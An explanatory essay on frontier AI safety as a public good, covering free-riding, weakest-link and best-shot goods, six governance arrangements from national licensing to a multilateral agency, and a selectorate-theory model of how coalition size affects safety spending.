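# Which governance arrangements for frontier AI provide safety as a public good

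## What makes AI safety a public good

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company or state project that trains them. Developers can lower the risks from their models by, for example, testing them for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents, guarding them against theft or slowing down their work. Each of these measures requires the developer to give up money, time or customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing for it, including rival developers and the residents of countries without an AI industry.

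Economists have studied public goods since the nineteenth century. Their theory predicts that people acting separately will supply too little of them, and scientists and policy researchers now apply it to frontier AI. Governance arrangements, from licences for a few companies to a worldwide body, differ in who decides, who pays and who checks. Whether an arrangement improves the supply of safety depends partly on what kind of good each safety measure is.

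### Rivalry and exclusion

Two tests sort the goods. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep people out. In the examples of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a grain of rice that Bob eats is gone for Sally, whereas the street light that Bob pays for shines on Sally whether he likes it or not. The combinations give four kinds of good:

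- Private goods are rival and excludable, like food and clothes.
- Club goods are excludable but not rival. Many people can watch a film at once, and the cinema can still turn away anyone without a ticket.
- Common goods are rival but not excludable, like fish in the open sea.
- Public goods are neither rival nor excludable. National defence is the standard case.

Whether a good is public doesn't depend on whether a government supplies it, and can change over time. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let stations exclude non-payers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats exclusion as a matter of technology, "not of logic". This matters for AI because a developer can often decide whether a piece of safety work will be open to all or only to some.

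The same tests apply to harms. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* classes an epidemic disease such as polio as a public bad that became "excludable" once people could protect themselves with a vaccine. A catastrophe from frontier AI would be a public bad if it harmed every party, whoever caused it, and no party could protect only itself. A measure that reduces such a shared hazard is almost by definition a public good.

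### Free-riding, and the party that pays anyway

Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the cost, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. Whoever pays alone loses 50, while the other gains 100. Bob is better off not paying whatever Sally does, because he gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays and 0 instead of −50 if she doesn't. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built, although both would prefer to split the cost and have it.

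Olson (1965) concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a common goal unless somebody forces them or offers each contributor a separate reward. This holds even if they all agree on the goal and the method. Small groups do better, but their members usually contribute less than would be best for all of them.

A small group does much better when at least one member gains enough to supply the good whether or not anyone else helps, which Olson called a privileged group. Suppose Bob values the station at 160, which is 10 more than it costs. He builds it alone, and Sally listens free and gains 100. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the member who values the good most pays the whole cost. Even a privileged group can supply too little of the good. If a stronger transmitter would cost 30 more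 and be worth 20 more to each of them, the pair would be better off with it, but Bob will not pay 30 for something worth 20 to him.

Only a handful of companies and states work at the frontier of AI, so they may form a privileged group. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, suggests that great powers might play Bob's part, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. It also warns of a risk missing from the radio station example. Great powers that decide separately may provoke each other into racing, which would reduce whatever safety they supply.

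A coalition can provide a public good in place of a single payer. If some members would gain from the good even after splitting its whole cost among themselves, they have reason to provide it without the rest. They then face a free-rider problem of their own. Someone cheated in a two-person trade can respond by walking away, but a coalition that stops providing a public good to punish outsiders loses the good too.

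Several recent works argue that AI safety is undersupplied for these reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on third parties. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows deployment or pays for standby capacity, while the benefits spread across everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is slightly more guarded about research, concluding that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research because it has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others. These conclusions are based on the structure of costs and benefits, and they don't establish how large the shortfall is for any one measure.

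### Six measures, sorted

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good that people ultimately want, safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help provide it. That good can be public while many of the tools are rival or excludable. Six common tools are classified below.

| Safety measure | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
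| Published alignment research | No | Not after publication | Public |
| Third-party evaluations | Testers' hours: yes. Findings: no | Yes, until the findings come out | Private service; club or public findings |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, if they circulate only within a group | Club or public |
| Secured model weights | No, as regards the lower risk of theft | No | Public, with a private benefit to the owner |
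| Restraint on speed | No | No | Public, for those who want it |
| Safeguards for paying customers | No | Yes | Club |

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Once a method is published, any developer can use it without leaving less for others. But the computing power, funding and specialists' time needed to develop it are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues note. A developer can also keep the method secret, so that it never becomes a public good. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" copies of their large models. It draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that private actors invest too little in ideas others can copy, so policy should spread the knowledge. Open small models would let outside researchers find safety methods that carry over to the large ones.

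In a third-party evaluation, a body outside the company tests a model. The testers' time is a private service, and a developer that books it leaves less for others. If a public institute had to test every model submitted, its testers' time would become a common-pool resource, and developers would probably have to queue. The findings are a club good while only the developer and a ministry may read them, and become a public good once published.

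Whether incident reports are a public good likewise depends on who receives them. A developer that reports a near-miss bears the embarrassment and perhaps the legal risk, while other developers learn from the report without bearing either. A closed group of developers can enforce reporting by removing members who read reports but never submit any. However, this arrangement keeps the lessons from everyone outside the group, including smaller developers who may need them most.

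Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, so some security exists without public policy. But they will spend too little on it, because they weigh their own losses from a theft and not the losses of people a thief might use the model to attack. Securing weights is in some tension with the proposal for open analog models, which releases the weights of small models for the sake of safety. The two can coexist only if the small models are too weak to be dangerous.

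Restraint on speed has the clearest free-rider problem of the six. If a developer delays a model so that safety work can catch up, everyone shares the extra time, and rivals may also take its customers. Its status as a good is also the most disputable. Nobody can opt out of a public good, so people who expect great benefits and little danger from faster AI must live with the slower pace that others chose. Anomaly (2009) raises a related objection in a review of Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, a book on global public goods. He argues that Barrett stretched the concept by including bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly thinks public goods should be outcomes that people actually want, rather than those that some moral theory recommends. By that standard, a slowdown qualifies only to the extent that people share the fear that motivates it.

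Safeguards that protect paying customers are club goods, which markets can supply. A company will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from leaking company documents. It has much less reason to pay for one that stops its staff from using the chatbot to harm strangers, and a customer who intends harm has no reason to pay for such a filter. The safeguards customers buy may therefore differ from those outsiders need.

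### Sum, best shot and weakest link

The measures also differ in how separate efforts combine. Public-goods theory traditionally added up the contributions, so the level of the good was X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules matter in practice. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, so X = min xᵢ (Hirshleifer 1985, *From weakest-link to best-shot*). For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets it, so X = max xᵢ.

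If five developers make efforts of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, the level of safety is 28 when efforts add up, 9 when only the best counts, and 2 when the worst sets the level. If one developer then does 3 units more, safety rises to 31 when efforts add up, whichever developer it is. When only the best counts, safety rises only if that developer started at 9 or 7, and when the worst sets the level, only if that developer started at 2.

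| Efforts | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 28 | 9 | 2 |
| 9, 7, 6, 4, **5** (last developer adds 3) | 31 | 9 | 4 |
| **12**, 7, 6, 4, 2 (first developer adds 3) | 31 | 12 | 2 |

Under the sum rule, it makes no difference who does the extra work. Under the best-shot rule, the last developer's 3 units add no safety. Under the weakest-link rule, they raise the level of safety from 2 to 4, but the third unit adds nothing until the developer at 4, now the weakest, also does more.

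The temptation to free-ride depends on the rule. In the first row, four of the five developers add nothing to a best-shot good, so their 19 units of effort are wasted and each has reason to wait for somebody else. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that does less than the rest lowers the level for itself as well, so it cannot free-ride on them. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments supported this. Weakest-link goods can still be provided inefficiently. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that when parties don't know one another's costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient. This applies to AI developers, who seldom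 know what safety costs their rivals.

This is compatible with Barrett's classification of global public goods, which *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) reproduces and applies to AI. Barrett argues that countries are likely to supply "single best effort" goods, such as deflecting an asteroid, and that these seldom need enforcement. Weakest-link goods, such as disease eradication, and "aggregate effort" goods, such as limiting climate change, generally do need it. If one country would lose more from the asteroid than the rocket costs, the countries form a privileged group, and that country will launch the rocket however many others free-ride. If no country would gain that much alone, all of them may wait. Anomaly adds that even capable states would rather let others pay.

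Barrett has two more categories. One is coordination, such as a common standard for oil tankers, where each country wants to do what the others do. The other is mutual restraint, where supply depends on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Limiting the speed of AI development is a form of mutual restraint. It resembles a weakest-link good if a single developer that keeps racing can create the whole hazard. If the danger instead grows with the number of developers racing, it is closer to a good that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, and a partial slowdown still reduces the danger.

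The other measures are easier to classify. Alignment research is largely best-shot, because one good method can serve every developer, though lesser results also add up. Wulfsohn placed the technical problems of controlling a superhuman AI in this category in 2016. Incident reports add up, since each one enlarges the record. Model security is weakest-link among developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous, because a thief needs only one copy and will target the least secure developer. Barrett's parallel is the securing of nuclear materials. Evaluations are partly best-shot, because the best testing method can serve every developer, and partly weakest-link, because one untested dangerous model may undo the benefit of testing the rest.

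Extra money for research should therefore go to the most capable team, while extra money for security should go to the developer with the weakest security. This gives the leading developers a selfish reason to pay for a laggard's security.

### Who has called AI safety a global public good

A global public good is one whose benefits reach people in all countries. The best-known use of the phrase for AI safety comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the September 2024 meeting in Venice, according to the organisers' notice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The participants' joint text, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), argues that the global nature of the risks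 "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

Their proposals, however, concern several goods. They ask for agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting and model registration, which rely on states pooling information. They also ask for a duty on developers to make a convincing safety case before deploying models above set thresholds, which relies on no dangerous developer escaping it. Finally, they ask for international funds for independent research on safety and verification, which relies on a few successes that everyone can use. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints a version of the statement in which the funds would grow to a third of AI research and development, but the archived copy has only "a significant fraction".

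Others have used the phrase differently. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement with three other texts from 2024. A Chinese report from the Shanghai World AI Conference in July treats the capacity to govern AI as the public good. The Manhattan Declaration, by 21 researchers and policy specialists, and the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, both from September, emphasize shared scientific knowledge.

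Blomquist and colleagues support calling AI safety a public good, but with reservations. Treating safety as everyone's responsibility may put less pressure on the few developers and states that create most of the risk, and companies may invest less in safety research if they must give the results away. The main difficulty is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, which they call the "safety-capability paradox." They consider incident protocols, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and tools that detect harmful content fairly easy to separate from capabilities. It is much harder to separate alignment research, improvements in reliability, and methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large for people to check. Evaluation can fall into either group, because a simple test protocol reveals little about how to build a better model, while a test that relies on sophisticated AI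 reasoning may reveal a lot.

A state in a technological rivalry helps its competitor when it publishes entangled work, so it may withhold that work even though its own citizens would be safer if everyone had it. This limits the publication of alignment research, the measure that looked most like a textbook public good. Blomquist and colleagues suggest remedies including trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure, which would protect sensitive details while still letting the main safety methods spread. Any research the intermediary withholds becomes a club good, and somebody has to decide who gets access to it.

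## Six ways to govern frontier AI, from licensing to a worldwide body

Proposals for governing frontier AI use both compulsion and separate rewards, Olson's two remedies for free-riding in large groups. The rewards are private benefits, such as profit, contracts or early access to models, which go only to the parties that decide or hold a licence. The leading proposals describe six types of arrangement: one government licensing a few developers, an agreement among developers, private certifiers authorised by government, a small group of leading states, one joint project, and a broad multilateral body.

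### One government licensing a few developers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could move towards licensing in stages. The government must first decide which models to regulate. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it is trained, so Belfield uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. When he wrote, several governments had settled on a threshold of about 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The threshold would rise over time so that only the few largest projects crossed it.

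A developer planning such a training run would at first only have to tell the government. Later it would have to make a case that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants, and eventually it might need approval before starting. Regulators could also decide, after independent tests, whether the developer may release the model. Meanwhile, the security rules for model weights would become stricter, and auditors would look for undeclared training runs, for example by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

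The government could enforce these rules by preventing developers that refuse oversight from accumulating enough advanced AI chips for frontier training. Access to chips would be a private benefit of the licence. If the licence kept competitors out, its holders would also earn extra profit, known as a licence rent. Belfield expects the burden on industry to be small, since only a few companies can afford frontier training and each does it once or twice a year. He warns that his argument weakens if computation stops driving progress, for example because better algorithms let smaller companies catch up.

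In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to thresholds based on models because a fixed threshold soon covers small firms that cannot afford to comply. Many thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. Ball would instead regulate the companies at the frontier, including their internal processes and all their models.

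A more recent proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would give the US government a weaker role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would have to test the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would publish the findings and their response, report critical incidents, secure their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. Congress would fund CAISI.

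OpenAI argues that rules should be national because the most serious risks cross state borders and only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise to assess them. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, giving developers a single set of rules. The company worries that CAISI will receive duties before it has the staff to carry them out, and that slow evaluations will discourage frequent releases. OpenAI would be one of the regulated developers, so it has a direct interest in an evaluator without a veto.

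### An agreement among developers

Developers could also make rules for themselves. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) writes that if one company alone gives up a harmful but profitable product, it risks losing customers to its competitors. If all the leading developers gave it up, none would lose customers to the others.

The proposals for cooperation are more modest and mostly concern sharing information. OpenAI asks for legal certainty that developers may exchange threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Developers need this certainty because competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. For the same reason, Ball thinks a government or private body must act as an intermediary. A joint decision to slow down would probably raise harder antitrust questions than a shared list of incidents, since competitors would be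 agreeing to hold back a product.

Developers set the terms of such an agreement, pay for it and bind only themselves. They can check one another or invite outside evaluators. Each learns from the others without repeating their work, but a developer that stays out can ignore the rules. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies took a step toward this kind of agreement by promising to publish the risk levels at which they would take extra precautions.

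### Private certifiers authorised by government

Ball proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join and which certifier to use. Certifiers would audit their developers once a year, and the commission would periodically audit the certifiers. Ball expects certifiers to compete on cost, among other things, which suggests that developers would pay them fees.

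In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits by victims) for harm caused by a user's misuse of its model. Ball compares AI to the telephone, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The protection would not cover a model that escaped during the developer's own tests, or a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Certification might also help developers win corporate customers.

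Several certifiers could try different methods and specialise, for instance in models whose weights are public. But developers might all choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax certifier, and B's model causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the licence, A loses its protection too, so A has a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start. This works only if A believes the commission would remove the protection of several leading companies at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, for use only after serious misconduct.

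He also worries about independence, because much of the expertise would have to come from the industry, and the experts might own shares in the companies they certify. He suggests making them sell those shares and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Government agencies are also prone to capture, in which regulators serve the firms they regulate.

Ball prefers a national scheme because he sees no current path to a global one, and he thinks private certifiers could later work across borders more easily than governments can. OpenAI's proposal rules out "blanket safe harbors" from liability, while Ball regards full protection from misuse claims as the best incentive to join. He accepts weaker versions, such as ending the automatic protection once damage exceeds $500 million.

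### A small group of leading states

A few states could use their control of chips to set conditions for everyone else. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not met agreed safety standards. The key members would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Importing states would have to follow standards they had not set.

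Belfield's case for a small group rests on the supply chain. Each sensitive nuclear item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in allied countries. The chips also become outdated quickly, so a state cannot stockpile them and then ignore the agreement. The members would begin with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies. They would then add random audits, followed by hardware features that reveal a chip's location or make model weights harder to steal. They would withhold chips from states that didn't comply only after these measures were in place.

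Member states would keep their own access to chips and their lead in AI. They would also protect their companies from a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a small group of like-minded states can also respond faster to urgent risks, but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

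Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, could look like an unfair division between privileged and excluded states, and might increase tension with China. He replies that US export controls already cause much of this, and that his version would at least offer excluded states a way in. Ball is more doubtful about chip controls. He points out that the US rules grew within about two years from a narrow list of products to a framework for large computing clusters worldwide, and he thinks further controls would give China more reason to build its own supply chain. Both expect China to try, but Belfield thinks success is years if not decades away, while Ball considers it inevitable and expects the controls to lose their effect once China succeeds.

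### One joint project

States could instead train frontier models together. Belfield proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and leading Western companies form a partnership to build a shared computing cluster for training them. He thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model for this than CERN, the European physics laboratory, though people often call such a plan a "CERN for AI". The United States leads the F-35 programme, and its allies pay into it at different tiers, which affect how much technology they receive and when. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

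The US government would make the decisions in the AI project, even though many parties would fund it. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions, and expects the US government to reject all three because it could face deadlock or be outvoted. Allies and companies would more likely have a right to be informed and consulted, and could leave if they disliked a decision. They would receive access to the models and a share of the profits, but the United States would have priority.

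For safety, the project would protect model weights from foreign intelligence services and evaluate models before, during and after training. Its lead over rivals should also leave time for safety work. In later stages, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the project first, or only to it, so private developers would have to join the project or work on smaller models.

Belfield includes allies because they bring money, chips, talent and energy, and because a project with many participants would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret, which should reassure adversaries. He leaves China out for fear of espionage. He ranks the allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, but second to a national project for security and last of the three for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements.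 His main worry is concentrated power, since the number of Western frontier projects could fall from perhaps four to one, which would reduce the variety of approaches to the technology.

### A broad multilateral body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful nuclear energy, has inspired many proposals for a worldwide AI body. Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help states share the benefits of AI. He includes benefit-sharing partly because the IAEA also combines oversight with promotion, and about 92% of UN members belong to it. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote checks, and inspections would come much later. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model rules for inspections.

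Belfield favors wide membership because states will accept limits more readily if others cannot undercut them. But he thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of the rivalry between the US and China, Chinese objections to US chip controls, and Western fears of spying. Such an agency would resemble an alliance more than the IAEA.

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four possible institutions:

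- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does. Broad membership would give its findings legitimacy, but might make agreement harder in a field with little settled science.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It may need to cover all countries, especially those with frontier developers. Its standards might come too slowly, and states might not join.
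- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give its members access. It could reach countries that companies serve poorly, but might also spread dangerous technology.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, computing power and access to models for safety research, which as a public good may lack funding without collective contributions. States and companies most concerned about the risk would start the project, and wider membership would later help its results to influence developers everywhere. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and those companies might refuse it access.

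In Ho and colleagues' proposal, the Safety Project would publish its safety findings for everyone as a public good, while its members could own or cheaply license any results with commercial value. A governance body could also offer a private benefit by reserving access to AI or computing power for states that accept its rules.

Bostrom doubts that a worldwide agency could be set up in time, because the history of international organisations suggests that it could take years or decades. He also questions whether a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its work secure.

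### The six types compared

Some proposals leave the funding open, and in those cases the table gives the likeliest payer.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom it binds | Who pays | Who checks | Main safety measures | Private benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government licensing developers | National government | Frontier developers in its territory | Taxpayers for the regulator; developers for compliance | Regulator and outside auditors | Evaluations, secured weights, incident reports; delay if the regulator can refuse approval | Access to chips, licence rent, legal certainty |
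| Agreement among developers | The developers | Those that sign | Each developer | One another, or invited evaluators | Shared incident reports and evaluation methods; possibly restraint on speed | Others' lessons, less duplicated work |
| Authorised private certifiers | Certifiers, under a government commission | Developers that opt in | Developers, through fees; taxpayers for the commission | Certifiers check developers; the commission checks certifiers | Safety and security standards, yearly audits | Protection from misuse lawsuits, reputation |
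| Small group of leading states | Chip-producing states | Members, and states that import their chips | Member states and chip companies | Members' auditors, perhaps with an international agency | Control of chips, secured weights, pressure for evaluations abroad | Access to chips, a lead in AI, protection from lax competitors |
| One joint project | Mainly the US government | Participating states and companies | Allied governments and private investors | The project's own evaluators, national oversight bodies, perhaps an international agency | Secured weights, evaluations, more time for safety work | Early access to models, profits, contracts |
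| Broad multilateral body | Member states | Member states and, through them, their developers | Member states | The body itself, from reviewing reports to inspections | Common standards, shared assessments of risk, safety research, monitoring | Access to AI and chips, technical help |

### Certifying jurisdictions and spreading ownership

Two further designs could be combined with several of these arrangements. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. Belfield explains that it would check whether a state regulates AI properly, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor individual companies and data centres. Models for certifying jurisdictions include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Belfield sees the two approaches as ends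 of a spectrum, since a body that certifies states may also want to know whether they enforce their rules.

Trade could give countries a reason to seek certification. Ho, Trager and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they keep out flights from countries that lack aviation certification. Either a small club with large markets or a worldwide body could do this. Certification is also less intrusive than international inspections of data centres, which states may resist for fear of exposing secrets to their adversaries. However, it leaves the daily supervision of developers to governments that may want those developers to beat their competitors.

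Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and investors around the world could buy their shares. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe release, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Some data centres might be in other countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promise.

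Different classes of share could separate profit from control. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry 1 vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000, and all three earn profits. If a company had a million Class A shares and a thousand Class C shares, and every share earned the same profit, the Class A holders would receive 99.9% of the profit but cast only half the votes. Anyone might buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. A limit of perhaps 20% would stop any one country from buying too much.

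Bostrom favours broad ownership because it gives powerful people in many countries a reason to protect the company and rival states a stake in its success. Shareholders would also live with the effects of its products, so they might care about more than profit. He argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation, which would shut out the 95.8% of humanity living outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a US project in which every American had an equal stake. But the worldwide estimate covers shares in general, and control of an AGI company could be far more concentrated if a few founders held the Class C shares.

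He concedes that people in poor countries would have little influence. He also concedes that technology may move too fast for ordinary regulation, so the host government might need officials inside the company. He does not expect shares alone to make rival states abandon their own AGI projects. He thinks rivals might scale those projects back somewhat, but would consider stopping only if racing had become overwhelmingly dangerous.

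## How the size of the deciding group affects safety: the winning-coalition model

Whoever runs one of these arrangements has money, staff and legal powers, and can use them to make everyone safer or to reward a few supporters. Selectorate theory, a general model of politics, predicts the balance between these uses from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory, set out in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office, while others survive corruption and war. They have tested it on data about countries, but Clarke and Stone argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the statistical technique used in those tests biased the results.

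### Leader, selectorate and winning coalition

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the voters and W is roughly a majority of them. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of lecture slides on the theory, gives the example of a one-party state in which S is the party's members and W is its central committee.

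In each round of the model, the leader divides a budget, R, between public goods and private benefits for the coalition, and keeps whatever is left. A challenger then proposes another division and another coalition. To take over, the challenger must leave the current leader with fewer than W supporters and gather at least W of their own. The model assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and after that to keep as much of the budget as they can.

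In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader can spend $1,000 either on a public good worth $20 to each person or on payments to the supporters the leader needs. Ten supporters would get $100 each and prefer the money, while 100 supporters would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The switch comes at 50 supporters, when a private share is also worth $20. The leader is no kinder when W is large, but private benefits have become an expensive way to please supporters.

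### How much of the budget goes to safety

In practice, leaders provide a mixture of the two. The following illustration shows how the mixture changes with W when the public good is safety from frontier AI. Suppose each member of the coalition gets a benefit of

a√x + √z

where x is spending on safety, z is the member's private benefit, and a is the weight the member gives to safety. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The leader pays for safety once but must pay the private benefit W times, so the budget is x + Wz = R.

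The best division is the one where a further unit of money would please members equally either way. Spent on safety, it adds a/(2√x) to each member's benefit. Spent on private benefits, it has to be split W ways and adds only 1/(2W√z). These are equal when √x = aW√z, or x = a²W²z. The share of spending that goes to safety is therefore

x/(x + Wz) = a²W²z/(a²W²z + Wz) = a²W/(1 + a²W).

With a = 0.3, the shares are:

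| Winning coalition (W) | Share spent on safety |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 190 | 94% |

The share reaches half when W = 1/a², which is about 11 here. The percentages depend heavily on a. If members cared more about safety and a were 1, a coalition of 3 would spend 75% on it. If a were 0.1, a coalition of 190 would spend only 66%. But for any given a, a larger coalition spends a larger share.

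The lecture slides reach the same conclusion with different preferences, where members value each unit of private benefit equally but each extra unit of public goods less than the last. The leader's spending on public goods then equals W, so a coalition five times as large gets five times as much. Public goods' share of total spending rises more slowly than in the table. With a budget of 200 and a selectorate of 100, it goes from 23% when W is 10 to 37% when W is 50.

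### Why supporters stay loyal, and what the leader keeps

A leader can spend less than the whole budget and still beat a challenger who offers to spend all of it, because the leader's supporters know they will keep receiving private benefits, while the challenger's supporters can't be sure of them. Once in office, the challenger will build a lasting coalition from the people they trust most, and nobody knows in advance who those will be. A supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in it. If the coalition has 10 places, that chance falls from 50% in a selectorate of 20 to 10% in a selectorate of 100, which makes defecting much riskier.

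In the same illustration, this lets the leader spend only 46 of a budget of 100 and keep 54. Suppose W is 10, S is 100, and members care as much about all future rounds together as about the present one. The challenger's best offer is worth 4.36 to a member this round. The leader can hold that member with a package worth only 2.96 a round, because people outside the coalition get only safety, which is worth 1.40. Staying is worth 2.96 now and 2.96 later, or 5.92 in total. Defecting is worth 4.36 now, plus a 10% chance of a coalition member's 2.96 later and a 90% chance of an outsider's 1.40, which also comes to 5.92.

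| W | S | Leader keeps | Safety | Private benefits, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 68 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 54 | 22 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 69 | 15 |

A larger W therefore increases spending on safety in two ways, because the leader spends more of the budget and devotes a larger share of that spending to safety. A larger S has the opposite effect. If the number of people competing for the same 10 places rises from 20 to 100, spending on safety falls from 30 to 22. Wide participation therefore doesn't protect safety if the leader still needs the support of only a few participants. In a public agency, the amount the leader "keeps" could be stolen money, but it could also be a budget for favourite projects or the freedom to do very little.

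The leader spends less on safety when members are more patient. If members cared four times as much about the future as about the present, the leader with W = 10 and S = 100 would keep 88 and spend only 6 on safety. Patient supporters have more to lose from exclusion, so they accept less now. This result is awkward for AI safety, where one might expect people who take the long view to get better protection.

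The loyalty effect requires supporters to feel secure under the current leader. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, relaxes this assumption, citing the purges that Stalin, Mao and others carried out among their own supporters. If supporters are as unsure of their place under the leader as under a challenger, the leader has no advantage and must spend the whole budget to match the challenger's offer. This suggests that an AI regulator gets the most loyalty from developers whose licences are safe while it stays in charge but might be lost under a successor.

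### When the required majority is very large

The figure of 94% for a coalition of 190 assumes a selectorate much larger than 190. When W is more than about half of S, the leader can stay in office with fewer than W supporters, because S − W + 1 loyal members are enough to stop a challenger from assembling W. The United Nations has 193 member states. In a body of that size where a challenger needed 190 votes, four loyal states would keep the leader in office, and the leader would divide the budget as if W were 4.

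| Votes a challenger needs, out of 193 | Supporters the leader must keep | Share spent on safety (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 97 (simple majority) | 97 | 90% |
| 129 (two-thirds) | 65 | 85% |
| 190 | 4 | 26% |
| 193 (unanimity) | 1 | 8% |

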